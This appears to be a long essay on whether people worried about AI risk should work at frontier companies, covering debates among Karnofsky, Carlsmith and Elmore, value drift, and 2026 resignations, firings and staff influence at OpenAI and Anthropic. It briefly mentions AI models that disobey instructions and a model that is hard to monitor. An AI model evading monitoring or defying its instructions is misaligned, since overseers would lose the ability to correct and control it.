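Wiblin asked whether people worried about AI should go to the most reckless company they could tolerate, since they might be needed more there. Karnofsky thought that eight or nine out of ten should join the most responsible company they could find, and one or two should do the opposite. He said that people do better work among colleagues who share their aims, and that a careless company shouldn't find it easier than a careful one to recruit safety staff. He also said companies reassign capabilities staff to safety when their safety staff leave. Someone who joins such a company may therefore just free a colleague to go back to capabilities work.

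Karnofsky's impression was that people who had gone where they seemed to be needed more had "walked away disappointed", though he gave no figures. Shlegeris thought an extra person was worth more where there were few safety staff, but the two differed mostly in emphasis. Karnofsky called the argument of *Ten people on the inside* legitimate, and he predicted that anyone who joined a company with no safety staff at all would have a terrible time.

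### Carlsmith's reasons for going to Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he wrote about how advanced AI might take power from humanity. In November 2025 he published a long explanation of his decision to join Anthropic, where he would help write the document that sets out how Claude, the company's AI model, should behave.

When Carlsmith took a job at Anthropic, he thought there was at least a 10% chance that the technology the company and its competitors were building would destroy humanity's future. He believed that no private company should be able to impose such a risk, that no developer had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that the possible benefits didn't justify the danger. He thought Anthropic was probably good for the world on balance, mostly because it could do useful things that only a frontier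 company can do, but he was less sure than he wanted to be. He would have considered the job even if the company did net harm, as long as his own work there did good.

Carlsmith's case rested mainly on direct work, and on learning at first hand about a process he had studied from a distance. He was wary of any argument that relied on Anthropic doing the right thing at great commercial cost. But direct work and influence are hard to separate in this job, because whoever drafts the document shapes the company's decision about how its model should behave. He acknowledged the important objection that most of the danger may come from models that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions would do little to prevent a catastrophe.

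A reader asked Carlsmith whether Anthropic's policy staff agreed with him, since many employees seemed to share his views but the company's lobbying didn't appear to reflect them. The question matters to anyone who hopes to influence a company by adding to the number of employees who share their views. Carlsmith thought he might have pushed harder for regulation than Anthropic had. Karnofsky, asked earlier whether the company should argue more loudly for strong laws, mostly declined to judge. He said calling for a policy doesn't reliably make it more likely.

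### The claim that no newcomer can slow development

Several software engineers had asked another critic about working at a frontier company, and he replied in 2025 that his answer was always no. Of the usual arguments for these jobs, he found the one about influence the hardest to take seriously. He thought nobody entering the field now could slow the development of superhuman AI from inside a company. He argued that the most reckless competitor sets the pace, that many of the safety-minded people who once worked at OpenAI had left, and that those still inside had to limit their objections to keep their jobs.

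He was similarly doubtful about joining to blow the whistle later. Companies would show the most sensitive information only to senior staff, some of whom already planned to speak out if they saw an imminent danger. A whistleblower usually gets only one chance, and there might never be one clear moment to take it.

The claim about slowing development is probably right. Even the defenders didn't expect a junior recruit to do that. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, by a researcher about to join a frontier company's safety team, warns that influencing a company is "probably far harder than you think". But slowing development is a demanding standard. A recruit who persuades a company to adopt one extra precaution has changed a decision, even if the next model isn't delayed.

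One reply accused the critic of being selectively fatalistic. The commenter argued that if a company has a 20% chance of building superintelligence that does what people want, someone who raised that to 20.01% would have done something incredible. The arithmetic is correct, since if failure would kill all of the roughly 8 billion people alive, an increase of 0.01 percentage points would save about 800,000 lives on average.

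Another commenter supposed that nonprofit researchers would have an 80% chance of solving the problem if they had enough time, and that a frontier company's work shortens that time. The commenter calculated that the recruit would do net harm if their work lowered the nonprofits' chance by just 0.0025 percentage points.

That figure follows if the two efforts are independent and either one is enough. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.2)(1 − 0.8), or 84%. Adding 0.01 points to the company's chance helps only in the 20% of cases where the nonprofits fail, so it adds 0.002 points to the total. A loss to the nonprofits matters in the 80% of cases where the company fails, so a loss of 0.0025 points cancels the gain.

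The first commenter replied that these probabilities weren't realistic, and they do look chosen to favour the nonprofits. The small-shift argument is a good reply to the claim that a tiny effect isn't worth having, but nobody could show that an ordinary recruit adds 0.01 points, or that the nonprofits lose less than 0.0025 as a result.

Defenders also made a more practical reply, that somebody inside a company has to adopt the safety research that outsiders produce. The critic answered that if outsiders wrote a complete manual for aligning AI, capabilities staff could probably follow it. But nobody has such a manual, and existing research is hard to apply. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that a safety team knows things outsiders often don't, such as which side effects the product teams will object to and which tests they trust. The defenders have better evidence on this point, although it comes mostly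 from people who do the job.

### Elmore on who changes whom

Holly Elmore campaigns with PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI models. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, Elmore (2025) told people at frontier companies to quit. She thought that one worried person had no chance of influencing a company of 1,000 that has duties to investors and fierce competitors, and that "the influence goes entirely the other way."

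In 2016 Elmore had still supported putting safety people into OpenAI, which was then small enough for them to affect its culture. She thought that chance had gone by the time ChatGPT appeared and the companies had a valuable product to race over. In her view, these jobs did the most harm by limiting what people said in public. Some employees were bound by confidentiality agreements, and people outside kept quiet because they wanted to be hired one day or had friends at the companies.

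One commenter asked what would happen if all the employees from the effective altruism movement left at once and people who cared less replaced them. Elmore expected almost nothing to change at the companies, but thought the movement would speak more clearly and have a better chance of doing good. Another commenter found it surprising that companies would pay such high salaries to people who weren't helping. Someone replied on Elmore's behalf that these employees could be helping the companies make money without making them safer.

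Others thought Elmore was overstating her case. One commenter said that working inside the companies hadn't inevitably corrupted the people they knew there. The commenter thought that people who wanted jobs in AI policy were under more pressure to watch their words than people who dealt with the companies. They also thought that a job at a frontier company could give someone more expertise and a larger audience. Elmore isn't neutral either, since a campaign to stop AI development gains from every employee who quits and speaks out.

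A commenter sympathetic to Elmore suggested that almost everyone thinks they influence others more than others influence them, which can't be true on average. This is a useful warning, but Elmore's argument makes an unnecessary comparison between how much the recruit changes and how much the company does. A recruit might change a great deal and the company only slightly, and the slight change could still matter more, because the company's decisions affect far more people. Value drift does threaten the recruit's later influence, because someone who has come to agree with their colleagues will no longer argue for a different decision.

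In *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, Elmore later concluded that she had been hypocritical, because she had herself been trying to influence the effective altruism movement from within. She said she would stop posting there. One person who replied had given $30,000 to PauseAI, partly because of her earlier posts, so she had had some influence from within, though much less than she wanted. Another, unsure whether she was right, thought social conformity was the main reason more people didn't openly oppose working at these companies.

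### How a job might change someone's views

Value drift is a gradual change in what a person believes or cares about, in a direction they wouldn't have endorsed beforehand. 80,000 Hours had already warned that pay and colleagues could each cause it.

Money is the easiest conflict of interest to see. According to one commenter on Carlsmith's essay, Anthropic was offering mid-level engineers and researchers about $550,000 a year. Staff also receive equity, so an evaluator whose report delays a product may lower the value of their own shares. Companies usually hand over equity in stages, which also rewards people for staying. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* suggests that the conflict is milder at Google DeepMind, where staff can sell their shares on the stock market, than at OpenAI and Anthropic, where staff could only rarely sell.

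Colleagues may matter more. The same researcher expected people's views to move towards the middle of the group they talk to every day, unless they are very confident and very good at arguing. Staff at a frontier company are probably less worried about AI than the average recruit to a safety team, and new staff may defer to impressive senior colleagues. Holding a prestigious job also gives people a motive to believe it is worth doing.

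Readers pressed Carlsmith on why someone whose work might count against a company's product would accept shares in the company. He replied that the conflict of interest was real, especially for leaders, but that he wanted the money, partly to give away and partly for his family and his own freedom. He would take the equity for now and give it up if his role or his view of the situation changed. He added that if only safety staff refused equity, they would earn far less than capabilities staff, and fewer good people would choose safety. A company could avoid this by paying safety staff the value of the equity in cash.

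An Anthropic employee who joined the discussion said that equity had almost no effect on how they argued inside the company. They thought their friends, their stable, high-status job and the pleasure of being in the know biased them much more. Someone replied that not noticing a bias is poor evidence that it isn't there. The employee accepted that outsiders had no reason to take their word for it. Another reader suggested that owning shares could even help someone argue inside a company, because a warning is more persuasive from a person who will lose money if colleagues heed it. Outsiders can't easily tell what is in a company's interest, so for them a speaker with no stake is better.

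The evidence for value drift is mostly people's own accounts, such as Nanda's remark about thinking independently. Several of OpenAI's safety staff left and criticised the company, Daniel Kokotajlo at great personal sacrifice, which is some evidence against the strong claim that everyone who joins becomes corrupted. But people whose views had drifted would have been more likely to stay and say nothing, so these departures can't show how common drift is.

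It's also hard to tell drift from learning. Someone who becomes less worried after a year inside may have picked up their colleagues' assumptions, or may have learned that the work is going better than it looked. Carlsmith would not promise in advance to ignore anything that brought him closer to his colleagues' views. To separate the two, someone would have to record people's beliefs before they joined and later compare them with those of similar people who stayed outside. Nobody in these exchanges cited such a study. Carlsmith has at least published his views in great detail, so readers can see whether they change.

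### Whether the safeguards work

A commenter on Elmore's post proposed precautions for people who take these jobs anyway. They could live on much less than their salary and save the rest, and keep enough friends outside the company that they wouldn't lose their social life by leaving. They could also say publicly what would make them reconsider or quit, and plan a way to check, as objectively as possible, whether the company was changing them. The commenter acknowledged that these precautions might all fail.

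Savings and outside friends make it easier to leave. They do less to help a person recognize that they should leave, since someone whose views have drifted won't want to. Outside friends may help with this too, if they are willing to be blunt.

Refusing equity removes one conflict of interest, but an employee's salary, colleagues and status can still bias them. Some employees give equity away instead. One Anthropic employee had made a legally binding pledge to give half of theirs to charity, the most the company would match. According to this person, Anthropic added three dollars for every dollar given by relatively early employees. Such a pledge greatly reduces what the employee stands to gain personally, but it may not make them more impartial. Their charities receive more if Anthropic is worth more, so they could still want the company to succeed for unselfish reasons.

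Carlsmith negotiated a safeguard for his public writing. Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely about everything else if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He agreed to tell the company's communications staff what he planned to write on AI. If he couldn't write as he wished, he would consider that a strong reason to leave. The arrangement directly addresses Elmore's worry about silence, though Carlsmith expected that informal pressure and lack of time could still hold him back.

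Written conditions for quitting seem the most promising in principle, because a person sets them before the job can affect their judgement, but they are hard to write. Carlsmith thought there might come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, but his essay didn't say what conditions would justify it, and readers asked him for them. Karnofsky, asked a similar question, wouldn't name a level of capability at which he would stop. He said he would want no part in building an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, his decision would depend on whether a pause would persuade anyone else to act, and someone with a condition like that can nearly always find a reason to carry on.

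No one has shown that any of these safeguards works. That would require comparing people who used them with similar people who didn't, and the discussions of 2025 offered only plans and personal impressions. Kokotajlo's case shows that a person can act against a very large financial interest, but not that any of these safeguards would help someone else do so. The burden of using them is small compared with the risk, so they are probably still worth using.

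### The facts in dispute

The two sides disagreed less about junior staff than their language suggests. Nanda didn't expect most recruits to win arguments with executives, and Carlsmith was as alarmed about the technology as many of the critics. They did disagree about several matters of fact, and the resignations and company decisions of 2026 would test some of these.

One question is how much a company can improve safety without much burden. Shlegeris, Nanda and Karnofsky all thought that precautions that placed little burden on a company could reduce the risk a lot. The critic who advised engineers against these jobs thought such work left the hardest problems unsolved while making it easier to justify building larger models. If he is right, a safety team could get everything it asks for and still make little difference.

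Karnofsky and Elmore also disagreed about what worried employees would achieve by leaving, although they nearly agreed about the effect on the companies themselves. Elmore expected the companies to carry on much as before, and Karnofsky, according to Wiblin, thought progress would slow only slightly if everyone who shared his fears stayed away from them. But Elmore believed that the people who left could build public support for regulation. Karnofsky said he constantly told people how frightening the situation was and it didn't seem to have much effect. He expected political will to come mainly from new evidence or a serious incident, and thought a frontier company was well placed to find such evidence.

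Other open questions are how much these jobs speed up AI development, how much they change the people who take them, and whether those people's views become more accurate.

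## Resignations and firings in 2026: what departing staff said about their influence

At least eight departures from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 bear on how much influence their staff have. Four people resigned, and OpenAI fired the other four. Of those who resigned, only Mrinank Sharma was clearly a safety researcher, and two of the others had worked on making models more capable. Three of those fired did safety work, and the fourth ran the team that wrote the rules for using OpenAI's products.

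### February: Sharma, Hitzig and Beiermeister

Sharma led a research team at Anthropic that worked on safeguards, the measures that stop people from misusing a model. On 9 February he announced his resignation in a letter to colleagues, which he also posted on X. He said he was proud of developing defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and getting them into use. This was influence as well as direct work, since someone at the company had to agree to deploy them. But he also said he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", both in himself and at Anthropic, where he said staff constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most.

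He didn't name a decision that had gone wrong, so it isn't clear what he had argued for and lost. His other reasons were personal, including a wish to write and perhaps study poetry. Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his research, and noted that he had been neither its head of safety nor in charge of its safeguards as a whole.

Zoë Hitzig, an economist, spent two years at OpenAI working on how it built and priced its models and on some early safety policies. She resigned on the day the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and explained why in *The New York Times*. She had once believed she could help the people building AI get ahead of the problems it would cause, but had slowly come to think that OpenAI "seems to have stopped asking the questions I'd joined to help answer".

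Hitzig feared that a company that depended on advertising would be tempted to exploit what people had told ChatGPT about their health, relationships and religious beliefs, though she did not object to all advertising. OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and to keep them from affecting ChatGPT's answers. Hitzig expected the first ones to follow those principles but worried that later ones would not. Her complaint is one of the year's clearest reports of lost influence, though it concerns a commercial decision and not the risk of a catastrophe.

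OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president for product policy, in January, *The Wall Street Journal* reported the following month. She had told colleagues that she opposed a planned "adult mode", which would let ChatGPT produce sexual content. She doubted that OpenAI could keep this material away from teenagers, or that its measures against child-exploitation content worked well enough. OpenAI said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, and that her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. Beiermeister called the discrimination allegation "absolutely false", and outsiders cannot check either account.

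In the same week, Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded its mission alignment team, a small group that promoted the company's mission to staff and the public. OpenAI moved the members to other teams, made their leader, Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist, and called the change routine. This was the second time in about 16 months that some of Miles Brundage's old projects had lost the team responsible for them. Outsiders can learn little from a reorganisation about whether the company listened to its staff.

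### Coxon's resignation and the colleagues who agreed with him

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September with seven posts on X. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), he was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. This was capabilities work, so his experience isn't direct evidence about safety jobs.

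Coxon thought neither company was acting responsibly. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". In his view, people at Anthropic understood the stakes well but believed that no one else would act responsibly, so they felt they had to get to superintelligence first despite the risk. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch "from a private company's Slack".

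His criticism of Anthropic is more awkward for people who hope to influence a company from inside. A well-informed recruit could at least try to explain the danger to OpenAI's staff if they haven't grasped it. But if Anthropic's staff already agree about the danger and carry on because of their competitors, another worried colleague adds very little. The recruit would have to change the staff's minds about racing, or make it possible for the companies to stop.

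Coxon did not say that he had tried to change either company and failed. He was fairly hopeful about coordination, and thought that incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face had made it easier for American companies to agree to slow down. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, and thought that doing so might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. After choosing to leave, which Hirschman would call exit, he asked researchers still at the companies to consider using what Hirschman called voice, by calling for different conditions instead of just carrying on with their work because "it's happening anyway".

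Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied on X within hours. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, adding that people at the company earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He also said that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He meant a plan for aligning superintelligence, and he didn't think the company was clearly on track to get one (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

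Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, posted a thread on X and said he was speaking for himself. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that senior staff worry about this more than junior staff do. In his view, commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors stop the companies from halting, and researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

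Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment (Huamani 2026, *'Gambling with our lives'*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", if the personal blog paddo quotes him correctly. Amodei also published a plan, which the blogger describes as one to keep building.

Hubinger and Marks made Coxon's claims more believable. Both knew the company from the inside and had reasons to keep quiet, since Anthropic had filed confidentially in June for a stock market listing that bad publicity could have hurt. Anthropic does not appear to have punished either of them. Senior staff could evidently be very frank in public, which counts in the company's favour. But being free to speak did not necessarily mean they could change what the company did. One of Anthropic's most senior safety researchers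 said that the company had no plan for its hardest problem, its chief executive seems to have largely agreed with the warning, and the company went on building more powerful models.

### OpenAI fires three safety staff

*The Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). The three published their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies on 8 October, and OpenAI issued a further statement on 9 October. Some coverage of that statement reads as if the firings had just happened.

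In its first statement, OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", and it mentioned a pattern of misconduct. In its second, it said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI has not published details of any violation.

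Each of the three said they were given a different reason. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the Hugging Face incident. He said the company's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him that OpenAI no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI told him aloud, but not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job.

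Balesni was working on commitments between companies to keep their models easy to monitor, which required a lot of contact with outsiders. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he said OpenAI told him he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. He called the firings "pretextual" and challenged OpenAI to write to the three of them directly if it had specific concerns.

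Wang said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department did not. The executive's messages were mixed in with hers. According to Korbak and colleagues, she opened a sensitive message by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

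The three also denied being the source of a September article in *The Information* about why OpenAI's Astra model was hard to monitor, and said the article had damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They had heard rumours about a leaked board-level memo, but said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

OpenAI's statements about METR are not entirely consistent. Forlini reports that the company did not link the firings to communication with METR. But OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and, in NPR's paraphrase, that the mishandling "went beyond" their work with an outside evaluation group. This suggests that some of the alleged misconduct involved an outside evaluator, which gives some support to Korbak's account of what he was told. But it doesn't show that the allegation was false or a pretext. METR declined to comment.

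Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation, and that they had followed the norms at the time. An employee could break a written rule that colleagues and managers routinely ignored, and the employer could then enforce it in good faith or use it to get rid of someone inconvenient. Outsiders would struggle to tell which had happened, and OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish for legal reasons.

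All three had been unusually influential for safety staff. Wang, for example, had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up, and 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition that used it. If the three are right about why they lost their jobs, their influence depended on contacts that OpenAI could later treat as misconduct. If OpenAI is right, they lost their influence by being careless with information. In either case, a recruit should take some precautions, such as getting written permission for outside contacts.

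The three said the firings had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang warned staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. No current employee has confirmed this on the record, though frightened employees would be unlikely to. An unnamed research leader at OpenAI wrote in an internal memo that the company strongly agreed with the three's recommendations and added, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

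They had feared in particular that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or greatly reduce outside auditors' access. But on 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the four organisations whose staff would assess the company's models on site.

The fear about access was better founded. On 12 September, Altman had promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the November programme fell far short of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and was glad the programme existed, but agreed that it did not meet Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling a different commitment,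 made under the White House Accord. Nobody has shown that the firings caused the narrower access.

### Zarkesh on motivated reasoning

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 to do reinforcement learning research on models that operate computers, and later led an internal research infrastructure team. Like Coxon, Zarkesh did not have a safety job. Zarkesh was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it, and resigned partly for that reason around late August 2026. The reasons became public in a letter dated 26 November and updated on 1 December.

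Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, accepts that Anthropic's founders were sincere and that the company selects for altruistic people, but traces the trouble to that altruism. In this account, staff who believe that Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to justify weakening a safety principle that might slow the company down. Zarkesh grew disturbed by how strong the case had to be before Anthropic would risk falling behind.

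Zarkesh supports this with a history of Anthropic's strategy. The company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. Eventually its people came to think it desirable to push towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. Zarkesh also says that competition led Anthropic to drop two safety policies. It removed its commitment to pause capabilities progress unilaterally under certain conditions, and it reversed a decision to end zero data retention, an arrangement under which it does not store customers' data.

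In the letter, Zarkesh credited Anthropic with valuable alignment research, important precedents on transparency, and several recent sacrifices, including bringing in external evaluators, delaying its next large pretraining run, and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work. Zarkesh still found the company's overall effect hard to defend. Zarkesh thought Anthropic had sped up the race by pushing the frontier itself, pressuring OpenAI and Google, and helping Chinese developers who train their models on the output of Anthropic's. Zarkesh also thought the company's distrust of competitors and of China had made cooperation harder.

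Zarkesh thinks this distrust is partly motivated reasoning. Anthropic justifies its own speed by saying that others can't be trusted to lead. This gives its staff an incentive to think badly of the others, since judging OpenAI more charitably makes their own work harder to defend. Zarkesh found it "deeply unsettling" to consider that work done with pride might have made the world worse, and saw the full extent of the bias only after leaving.

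The 2025 arguments about value drift lacked a first-hand account of the bias like this one. But it is one person's account, and Zarkesh spent the three months after leaving in hundreds of conversations with people at other AI companies, AI safety researchers and journalists, who have biases of their own. If colleagues at Anthropic could influence Zarkesh's views, so could these new contacts, in a different direction. Anthropic does not seem to have replied publicly.

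In the letter, Zarkesh also discussed figures OpenAI published in November on how well its models predict text, which can serve as a rough measure of progress in pretraining. Zarkesh saw their publication as a conciliatory gesture, since companies guard such figures closely and OpenAI had no assurance that its competitors would do the same. Companies could use the measure to agree on a pace of development, though Zarkesh acknowledged that it was crude and might suit OpenAI's commercial interests. Zarkesh worried that Anthropic's staff would find reasonable objections to any such proposal and be unable to tell whether they were objecting for the sake of safety or the company.

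### What kind of failure each of them reported

None of the eight said that staff have no influence. Hitzig came closest, because she thought OpenAI had stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer. In the formula for expected influence, this lowers *D*, the chance that an important decision is still open, so even a good argument is less likely to have an effect. Of the eight cases, hers also has the least to do with catastrophic risk.

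Coxon and Zarkesh described staff influence as weaker than competitive pressure, and Marks, who stayed, gave a similar explanation of why companies keep building. Many people at Anthropic can be heard, so *H* may be high there. But if leaders will only consider options that keep the company near the front, safety staff can win arguments about how to build a model but almost never about whether to build it. Sharma's account partly fits this pattern, since he wrote about pressure to set values aside but didn't say how much of it came from competitors. He also got defences into use, which fits the view that precautions that require little sacrifice are easier to win than delays.

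The four firings at OpenAI are the possible cases of punishment for speaking, and the company denies it in all of them. Korbak, Wang and Balesni made the accusation themselves and gave details. In Beiermeister's case, the suspicion rests mostly on OpenAI having fired her after she opposed a product. It would be wrong to count all four as proven retaliation, or to dismiss them because the company gave another explanation. Even unproven cases can reduce influence, because colleagues who believe the firings were retaliation may keep quiet.

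### Whether resigning in public achieved more than staying

Coxon's resignation had by far the largest documented effect on public attention. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani. According to paddo, they had 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already called for AI regulation, agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Coxon also prompted two senior researchers to state publicly views they had presumably held for some time.

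There is no comparable evidence that Coxon changed a company's decision. Nolan reports that on the day he resigned, OpenAI told reporters it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August. Altman made his promise about outside evaluators four days later, so the publicity may have helped. But neither NPR nor Mowshowitz credits Coxon. NPR describes the promise as a response to safety concerns in general, and Mowshowitz describes it as a response to a similar pledge by Anthropic.

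The other resignations appear to have had smaller effects. Hitzig does not seem to have changed OpenAI's plans for advertising, and Sharma did not ask for a particular change. Zarkesh's letter is too recent to judge. The three fired researchers got OpenAI to endorse their recommendations publicly, but the company had already promised the most concrete one, access for outside evaluators, before it fired them.

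There is slightly better evidence that people who stayed changed decisions. More than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter in July asking for ways to slow automated AI development, and Nolan suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to such concerns. The companies' own security incidents were another obvious cause. The comparison is also uneven, because many people signed the letter while Coxon acted alone.

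How much a person gives up by resigning also depends on the job. Coxon was a pretraining researcher at Anthropic, and by his own account of the danger, the world lost nothing when he stopped doing that work. A safety researcher who resigns in protest gives up useful direct work as well as any influence from inside, and few can expect to reach as large an audience as Coxon did.

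## Company decisions of 2026 that staff did and did not change

By autumn 2026 there were also reports of staff getting their way. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), published by Axios on 2 October, described a small group of elite researchers with "extraordinary influence" inside OpenAI and other leading companies. Its main examples were a political donation that OpenAI's president dropped, OpenAI's support for two state bills, Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon, and a petition about the pace of AI development.

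In most of these cases, a company or one of its leaders moved towards what staff wanted. It is harder to tell whether staff caused the change, because customers and politicians often wanted the same thing and the companies also had serious security incidents to respond to.

### Brockman's second $25 million

Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political group that can spend unlimited sums on elections. It has campaigned against candidates who want stricter rules for AI and its data centres, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). The group said that Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, would give it $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. In February it told *The New York Times* that it expected the second half by the end of March.

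Greg Brockman did not make the second $25m donation. In June he told OpenAI's staff on Slack that he had "no plans to donate more at this time" and that he felt terrible that the group had become "so much of a distraction for people here". Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, adds that employees had criticised the first gift as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation, although Brockman said he had made it in a personal capacity.

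OpenAI also distanced itself from the group. On 1 June its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, previewed a blog post on the company's politics for employees. In the published version, OpenAI said that no outside political group spoke for it. In July some employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance.

*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which drew on internal Slack messages, credits staff with Brockman's reversal. The Guardrails Alliance credits pressure from both inside and outside OpenAI, though it has an obvious interest in saying so. Brockman's own message is better evidence than either. He mentioned his colleagues' reaction when he told them he had stopped, but he didn't say it was the reason.

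Brockman was also under pressure from a consumer boycott called QuitGPT, which said in June that 700,000 people had pledged to cancel ChatGPT, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). The boycotters were also angry about another $25 million that he had given to MAGA Inc., which supports Donald Trump. But Brockman may have had doubts before the arguments of June. He told *The Wall Street Journal* in May that he disagreed with some of Leading the Future's spending, and the second payment was already late by April.

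Staff probably made a difference here, and this is the best-supported case of the year. 80,000 Hours probably has it in mind when it tells current employees that they have leverage. But the decision concerned one executive's own money, and its effect on American politics was limited. Leading the Future had also received $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The Business Index's *OpenAI's Greg Brockman Wants AI Safeguards Yet His $25 Million Backs Candidates* (2026) noted in October that Brockman's first gift was still supporting candidates who oppose the safeguards he says he wants.

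### OpenAI's support for two state bills

In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, California's bill on the most powerful models. In 2026 it backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, "at the 11th hour", a California bill on independent auditing. Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped move the company from resisting regulation to working with lawmakers in several states.

An OpenAI spokesperson gave a different explanation, saying that the company had a lot of internal debate but that its positions ultimately depended on "what we're seeing in our own technology" and on the speed of progress. Staff could still have influenced those positions, because executives learn what the technology can do largely from researchers, and a researcher who shows them an alarming test result may be arguing for regulation at the same time.

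Public opinion is a simpler explanation. Sources close to the companies told Curi that executives had adapted as the political backlash grew and safety incidents drew more scrutiny. Once some regulation looked inevitable, it made sense to help write it. A company reasoning this way might well endorse a bill at the last moment, after seeing whether it was likely to pass. But an endorsement would also come late if staff had spent months persuading executives to give it.

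Someone close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy. The remark is somewhat better evidence of the researchers' influence than their own account, because this person had no wish to flatter them. It could also have been meant to press executives to overrule their staff. A White House official was happier with OpenAI, calling it an incredible partner and citing the accord it had just signed with the president.

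On this evidence, staff probably affected when OpenAI changed its position, or how firmly it supported the bills. The company probably wouldn't have kept opposing all such laws even without staff influence.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Curi also reports that researchers complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon, after the company clashed with senior officials earlier in the year. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed public letters at important moments in their companies' dealings with the government.

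This case is much weaker evidence of staff influence than the donation. Curi doesn't specify which terms the researchers objected to, or whether Anthropic got different terms because they objected. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already quarrelled with the military, so the researchers may have been urging him to do what he already wanted to do. They could still have had some influence by making it harder for him to give way. They did not keep Anthropic's models out of military use. According to *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026), the Pentagon relied heavily on the models in its war on Iran.

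### The "pacing the frontier" petition

In July 2026 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement about AI systems that automate AI research. They feared that progress could become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace this work deliberately. The statement had 1,134 signatures on 28 July (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026) and later 1,171.

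The petition had support from management. Amodei and four of his co-founders at Anthropic signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and the chief scientist of Meta AI. The signatories said they addressed the government because every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote beside his signature that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally."

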